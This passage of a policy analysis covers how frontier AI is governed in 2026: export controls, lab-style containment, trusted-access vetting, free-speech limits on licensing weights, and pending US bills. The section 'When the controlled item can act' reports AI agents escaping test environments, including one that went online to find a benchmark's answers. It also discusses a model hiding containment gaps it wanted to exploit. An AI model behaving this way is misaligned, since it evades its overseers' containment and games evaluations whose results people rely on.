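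Moonshot's standard has the same weakness as a moving baseline for uplift, because a developer that promises only not to exceed the best available model can publish something more dangerous as soon as a rival does. The standard still restrains Moonshot, which gave up some performance to meet it, and no American regulator could have required the company to do so.

In August, Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was about as long as the first step in the estimate above. Epoch AI later used the same model for its attacks on Firefox.

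China's government has also begun to act. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The stated reason is attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. The draft was still open for comment late that month.

It is unclear whether China would count publishing a general-purpose model's weights as exporting such a tool. If it did, the rule would apply to the developers of most of the leading open-weight models, whom US licensing cannot reach. Otherwise, the rule would mainly affect specialised security products, and might repeat the trouble the 2013 Wassenaar text caused for people who report security flaws across borders. The White House's voluntary review has a similar gap, since it reportedly leaves out open-weight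 models.

### When the controlled item can act

Publication, theft and distillation all involve a person who decides to move a capability. Export law focuses on exporters, the select agent program on holders, and the Chemical Weapons Convention on people with a prohibited purpose. Plutonium stays where people put it, and a virus cannot seek a way out, though it can escape by accident, for example through a torn glove.

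An AI system can look for a way out of a test environment without anyone wanting it to escape. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left the bounds of an evaluation in July. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

In that case, a rule based on purpose leaves nobody to prosecute unless it also punishes carelessness. Under an export rule, it is hard to identify who made the transfer. The select agent program fits better because its duties do not depend on intent. A laboratory must prevent releases and must report any that occur, even if nobody was at fault.

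OpenAI described new containment measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, and several resemble those used in biology laboratories. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Laboratories similarly keep the deadliest viruses in sealed rooms at lower air pressure, so that any leak draws air inwards. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, somewhat as laboratories require people and materials to pass through airlocks and decontamination.

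The comparison is weaker for testing. Engineers can check a laboratory's filters and seals on a schedule because the virus will not find new ways through them between checks. OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually. This is sensible because a capable model may find gaps that people miss, but a model that wanted to escape might have a reason not to report them. People would still need ways to check the containment that do not rely on a model's honesty.

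OpenAI has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, whereas a laboratory cannot switch off an infection. In this respect a model is easier to stop than a virus, but only if someone notices the problem in time and the model is still running on OpenAI's machines.

Unlike a laboratory registered for select agents, OpenAI chose its own measures and could relax them. Licensing could require developers to take such measures, but it would be much harder to enforce them on everyone who downloads an open-weight model that can act on its own.

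## Can users be vetted at the scale of AI?

A developer that hosts a capable model can limit access to people it trusts, provided it can tell whom to trust. The select agent program vets about 8,900 people. More than a billion people use AI, over 100,000 times as many.

Most users never need a restricted ability. For example, programmers can use Anthropic's public models to review their own code and fix known problems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. That is a small fraction of all users, but far more than the 230 organisations registered for select agents.

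Anthropic and OpenAI now vet some of these people through trusted access programs, which give approved users models or model capabilities that the public cannot use.

### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic at first chose for itself which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June this first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

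In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme, in which security teams apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
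| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of past work, such as public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. The organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks on its staff.

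The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier, but Glasswing members moved into it without a new review for current models. The October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several grounds for caution, including that an organisation mainly serves armed forces, spies or police, or that someone could compel it to hand over its access.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps members' requests and the models' answers to check for misuse, and with Mythos models it keeps them for 30 days by default. Some customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it, which leaves Anthropic less to investigate if something goes wrong. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It has published partner numbers for Glasswing but apparently no total for the wider program.

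### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's program for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, and Red adds models trained for tasks such as developing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each setup completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login:

| Setup | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public access | 1.5% |
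| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

This is OpenAI's own test. It covers only advanced requests, so Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work. But for anyone who needs to demonstrate an attack, nearly all the benefit comes with Red, which individuals normally cannot apply for.

OpenAI says individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations go through a "Know Your Business" check by an outside company and then OpenAI's own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September 2026 thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. In its first year, Daybreak had therefore approved more than eight times as many entities as the select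 agent program has registered.

The life-science program depends more heavily on vetting. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse clearly malicious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the primary safeguard and says that no automated filter blocks answers in real time. OpenAI checks that an applicant has a genuine scientific mission, a credible use for the model and proper oversight of its staff. After granting access, OpenAI looks for activity outside the approved purpose and can restrict or revoke access. If it approves the wrong laboratory, it may discover the mistake only after the model has answered that laboratory's questions.

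OpenAI has since divided Rosalind into two tiers, Discovery for everyday science and Research for frontier work, with stricter monitoring in Discovery. It limits both to approved organisations and academic laboratories, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

### Compared with a clearance and a licence

Anthropic's Red Team Access is probably the closest of these schemes to the government ones:

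| Step | Select agent clearance | Export licence | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A laboratory names everyone who will have access | An exporter names an item, a recipient and a use | An organisation names its testing team |
| Checks | The FBI searches each person's records | An officer checks the recipient and the stated use | Anthropic checks the organisation, the applicant and evidence of past work |
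| Decision | Federal officials | BIS, often with other departments | Anthropic |
| Waiting time | Up to a year in one reported case | 62 days on average in 2025 | Two weeks or more |
| What it permits | Listed agents and planned work | Stated transfers | Security work within the tier |
| Later checks | Inspections, often unannounced | Visits to some recipients | Stored requests, automatic flags and human review |
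| Withdrawal | The laboratory must stop work, but still has the pathogen | BIS cannot recall knowledge already shared | Anthropic can cut off the model remotely |

The AI programs are better at monitoring users and cutting off their access. A developer can examine every request, whereas an inspector might visit a laboratory once in 18 months. The programs are weaker at investigating people. Anthropic verifies the applicant but leaves background checks on the rest of the team to their employer, and no government inspector confirms that the employer has done them.

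Delegating part of the vetting also lets these programs grow. An administrator can add a colleague within the limit without a new application, and software can check a passport in minutes. Investigating each user's background would take far longer, and is probably the part of a clearance that would be impractical at this scale.

Companies also make nearly all the vetting decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI developers help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI says that buying a subscription does not guarantee approval, but both OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the users they approve. Anthropic also sells a tool for finding software flaws, so it may be judging applications from competitors. Neither company's help pages describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

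### One million applicants

Suppose a million people apply to use a restricted model, and ten of them plan to misuse it. The developer's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones.

| Applicants | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 honest | about 10,000 | about 989,990 |

Only about one refusal in 1,100 is correct, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous. The check is still useful because it cuts the share of malicious users from one in 100,000 applicants to one in 990,000 approved users. One malicious user may be tolerable if the model could help with hacking, but too many if it could help someone start an epidemic.

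The developer could reduce the harm to honest applicants by having people review the refusals. If each review took an hour and each reviewer worked 1,800 hours a year, this would take five or six reviewers a year, which a large company could easily afford. If the developer instead checked a billion users, it would wrongly refuse 10 million of them and need more than 5,000 reviewers. This is a good reason to vet people only for access to particular abilities and leave ordinary use open.

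Letting refused applicants try again also gives malicious users another chance to be approved. Anthropic allows another attempt after seven days. If the result of each attempt were independent, one more try would cut the number of honest people refused from 10,000 to 100, but would raise the expected number of malicious users approved from 1 to 1.9. In practice the results are not independent, because an honest applicant whose passport the software cannot read will probably fail again, while an attacker can return with better documents.

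The 90% detection rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high. Identity checks catch people who use false names, but they cannot show what someone with a genuine passport and a real job intends to do. If the check caught only half of the malicious applicants, five would get through and the developer would still refuse 10,000 honest people.

### Nationality, affiliation and record

A nationality rule is easy to write, but a developer may be unable to apply it, as the June shutdown showed. Identity documents solve only part of this problem. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. A driving licence often doesn't show citizenship. A passport does, but it may not show that its holder is a US permanent resident and so exempt from the deemed-export rule.

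Many users also never log in to the developer's service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign contractor might reach a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool that sends it requests. The contractor's employer would then have to know the nationality of everyone who uses the tool. These checks would establish users' nationality, which is weak evidence of what they plan to do.

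Institutional affiliation is more informative, because an employer can supervise its staff and has something to lose. OpenAI's contract for cyber access makes customers responsible for everything done with their approved accounts, and for third parties' claims if they break the terms. An independent researcher could rarely pay such a claim. But independent researchers find many security flaws, and a rule based on affiliation excludes them from the highest tiers, however skilled or trustworthy they are.

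Evidence of past work is fairer to small firms and harder to fake than a job title. It still favours people with established careers, and an experienced attacker might have some genuine work to show.

The anthrax case suggests that a clean record doesn't rule out an insider threat. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* therefore asks customers to name someone who watches for insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In AI programs, a thief can also use a trusted person's account from another country, a danger that pathogen laboratories mostly don't face. The physical keys make this much harder, but they don't prevent misuse by the account's owner.

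### The costs of refusing people

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and expected this to frustrate users. It said that blocking this broadly let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

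Approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. One user reports in a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had been approved for more than a month, lost access because of the error and then failed the new check.

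In another post, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in South Korea reports that the system eventually rejected them before checking a passport. OpenAI's support staff could not override the result or explain the criteria. Keeping the criteria secret makes sense if attackers would study them, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting mistakes. A few complaints show that such mistakes happen, but they don't show how common the mistakes are.

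Biologists have had fewer options than programmers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions, which left biologists and chemists with the less capable Opus models while the company built an access program with the US government. Vetted life scientists can now apply through that program for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise acknowledges that the company's standard protections can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

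Foreign partners often wait longer for access or have fewer ways to get it. Some do get it early. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos Preview. But after the June shutdown, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first, and on 30 June it was still working with the government on access for its international partners. OpenAI's special route for academic biology laboratories is open only to US universities, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws these limits left unrepaired or how much they slowed research.

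The developers' main reply is that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, mostly to subsidise Daybreak for water utilities, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but that they reduce the risk when combined with other protections.

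Developers can also let people benefit from a restricted model without vetting all of them. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved security firm can use a restricted model on a client's software and give the client a report or repaired code. The client never sends the model a request or sees its raw answers. A small hospital could have its systems checked this way without employing anyone who would qualify for access, though it would still have to install the fixes.

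## Who has the authority to control models?

Anthropic and OpenAI can decide whom to trust with a restricted model because they own it. For a government to make that decision for them, it needs a law authorizing it to do so, and the law has to survive a challenge in court. In the United States, one of the first challenges would probably be on free speech grounds.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to punish speech and harder still to stop it in advance. A prior restraint is a rule or order that prevents someone from publishing without permission, such as a law requiring a censor's approval for films, or the court order against *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Courts distrust prior restraints because the public cannot judge what officials have wrongly blocked.

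The closest precedents are two academics' lawsuits over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He complained that he could not teach the method, present it at conferences or post it online (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code is speech.

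In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled, by two votes to one, that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The panel found that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and denied applicants court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

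Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges must consider what the code does when it runs, and that national security can justify some restrictions. It sent the case back because the export rules had changed, without deciding whether the old ones were lawful. A year later a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unscrambling DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

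Model weights are further from ordinary speech than any of this code. A training process, not a person, sets the individual numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Their main use is to make a computer do something. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

There are reasonable arguments that controls on model weights could restrict speech. Like weights, a digital recording of a symphony is a long list of numbers that nobody reads, but a government that banned it would be restricting expression. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. People use models to write essays and letters, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect that text as the user's speech, although the model has no rights of its own. A rule that took a model away from everyone could therefore burden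 its users' speech even if the weights are not speech.

The view that weights are mostly a tool seems stronger, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on it. The answer may also depend on what a law restricts. A rule against publishing the weights of any model that can break into hospital computers targets what the file can do. But if a rule barred models from discussing certain political subjects, it would target ideas, and courts would probably strike it down whatever the legal status of weights.

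Restrictions on research would face a much harder test. Several proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty, would ban the publication of some AI research, much as US law keeps atomic weapons data secret. Mark and Scher call this a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An immediate threat is difficult to show if the danger comes from a model that somebody might train years later using the published method.

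### Protections for an applicant

Licensing the release of models is easier to defend than banning research. Mark and Scher consider licensing an administrative prior restraint, like a film licence, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems prudent, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights are speech, the court might strike down the whole regime.

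The usual source for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state film censor. The Court required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor had to prove that the film was unlawful, and a judge had to decide promptly. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator might have 30 days to approve a model or ask a judge to block it. If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

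Courts demand less of a licensing rule that does not depend on the content of speech, such as one requiring a permit for a large gathering in a park. The rule must still give officials clear standards and let applicants go to court, but officials do not have to start the lawsuit. A rule that requires a licence for model weights based on the model's hacking ability might fall into this category.

The Constitution also forbids the government to take someone's property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher think this poses little threat to a licensing law, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence has a better claim to a hearing than one that has only applied. In an emergency, officials can often act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme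 Court let Chicago's health officials seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage warehouse without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue later.

The export order of June 2026 offered few of these protections. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice and set no deadline for the government to justify it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than the ordinary claim that a decision was unreasonable.

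The department's reliance on old export statutes is also a weakness. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI would need new legislation, though they allow that emergency powers might cover a restriction in a true emergency.

### Executive Order 14409

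The White House has built a review system through Executive Order 14409, without new legislation. President Trump signed the order at the start of June 2026, days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article by two members of Congress, both describe the reviews as voluntary. The opinion article adds that each review lasts 30 days.

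The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but not to make it a crime for a company to release a model unless an act of Congress already gives him that power. The framework that agencies drew up under the order might have settled how far the reviews go in practice, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

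| Question | What is known | What the public cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New frontier models, reportedly not open-weight ones | Where officials draw the line |
| Tests | Officials look at hacking abilities | Which tests they use, and what result would worry them |
| Deadline | 30 days | What happens if officials want longer |
| Appeals | No published procedure | Whether a developer can contest an objection |

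Conner's description of the system as de facto licensing seems fair. A voluntary review can work as a licence if companies are afraid to skip it, and the June order and Kessler's July warning to developers gave them reason to be. Unlike applicants for most licences, however, these companies cannot read the conditions.

On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This accord was voluntary too. In October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

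*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear what law, if any, would let the SI Force penalise a developer that missed the deadline. The deadline may still be effective for the same reason as the voluntary reviews. It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist. When a House bill proposed a market of private safety auditors in July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that the market would take years to set up. A developer in a hurry might hire a firm with little experience, or one that expects to be hired again if its report is favourable.

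### Three bills

Congress could give these arrangements a firmer legal basis, and had three substantial proposals before it in early December. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a House Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act, whose first version she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

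All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them as follows:

| Bill | What it controls | Who evaluates the model | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release, which needs approval in advance | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval |
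| SAFE AI Act draft | Use inside the company as well as release | Government staff based in the company | Safety standards set by the government |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, which the government can block | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

If only the California company's own engineers used its model that can find and exploit software flaws, the MONITOR Act would not require approval until the company wanted to release the model. The SAFE draft would require government evaluators to test it before the engineers started using it. This is close to the select agent program, whose rules apply once someone possesses an agent, though the company could still finish training the model before the test. All three bills seem to leave transfers to foreign employees and customers mainly to export law.

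The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs used to train them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would probably raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publication, because a company could still write about its methods while running fewer experiments.

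Another clause would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. This would help when an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks another company, which a purpose rule handles badly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, also promises civil penalties, emergency powers and due process for companies.

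The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers, but its July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026), set a minimum scale of harm. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That would exclude petty crime committed with a chatbot, but someone would still have to judge from test results whether a model creates such a risk. Without binding standards, a developer might not know what the regulator expected until the regulator blocked its model, and a judge would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

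The July text also placed more duties on larger developers. According to a commentary on the bill, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. ARI objected that the July version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The revision partly addresses this by letting the government block a release.

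### Who should test, and who should review?

Senators also disagree about who should test models. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a fourth bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block certain models and let companies contest a block in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The negotiators had not published any text at that point, and Hashim and Irwin judged in October that a deal was still a long way off.

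Government testers don't depend on the developer for their fees, and they can use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff, and their colleagues in defence and intelligence may want to use the model. Independent organisations could probably hire faster. Schiff, who favours them, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require monitors inside every company, not only those that volunteer. These organisations would need protection from the commercial pressure on any auditor whose client can replace it, which a regulator could provide by assigning them to developers and setting their fees.

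Earlier proposals gave this power to other departments. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have kept an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. Energy has experience with nuclear hazards, while Commerce has CAISI and the export licensing staff. Commerce also promotes American exports, which might make it reluctant to block a leading American product.

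A right to sue helps a developer only if the court can act in time. Even a successful case could take a year, and by then the model might no longer be wanted. A judge may also know little about AI and tend to accept whatever the government says about national security. A fixed timetable and a small panel of judges with technical advisers would help more than a general promise of judicial review.

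### State law

Some state officials are acting before Congress does. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety protections, Lau and colleagues report. A June House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them permanently. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

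The Senate negotiators' plan would override state laws. Companies can fairly argue that fifty different rules on what counts as a dangerous model would be hard to follow, especially since a model hosted in one state is available in all of them. But a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave the public less protected. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

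Companies are also trying to shape the federal rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

None of the December bills is likely to pass soon. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. For comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about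 five months.

### Speed, secrecy and published rules

The slowness of rulemaking is a good argument for letting the executive act alone. Agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher think the mismatch between this process and the pace of AI could be the biggest obstacle to a licensing system. The Commerce Department's letter, by contrast, took effect the same evening.

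Officials also have good reasons to keep some information secret. A public explanation of why a model is dangerous could show attackers how to get past its safeguards, or reveal what US intelligence knows about those attackers. If officials published their exact test questions, developers could train a model that does well on them but is still dangerous in other ways. A private warning gives a company time to fix a fault before anyone exploits it.

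Secrecy makes it hard to tell a careful decision from a careless or vindictive one, as the June order showed. Without published rules, developers have to guess what officials want, and a company with good contacts in Washington can guess better than a small company without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the June order, similarly argues that the public should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith" without evidence it can verify.

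The older hazard regimes publish their rules but keep dangerous details secret. Anyone can read the list of select agents, but not a laboratory's security plan. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for models. Within six months, government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories, along with the protections each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

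For AI, officials could publish the hazard levels, the deadlines, who makes the decision and how to appeal it, but keep the test questions and details of unrepaired flaws confidential. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, as they already do in some national security cases. This is less fair to the company than an open hearing, because it may not see all the evidence against it, but it is better than having no judicial review.

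Congress could let the Commerce Secretary halt a model immediately for up to 14 days, with any extension depending on evidence shown to a court. Temporary restraining orders follow a similar rule. When a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under such a limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, the day the department sent its second letter. Fable 5 would have come back four days sooner, unless the government had persuaded a judge that the next bypass was dangerous enough to keep the model switched off.
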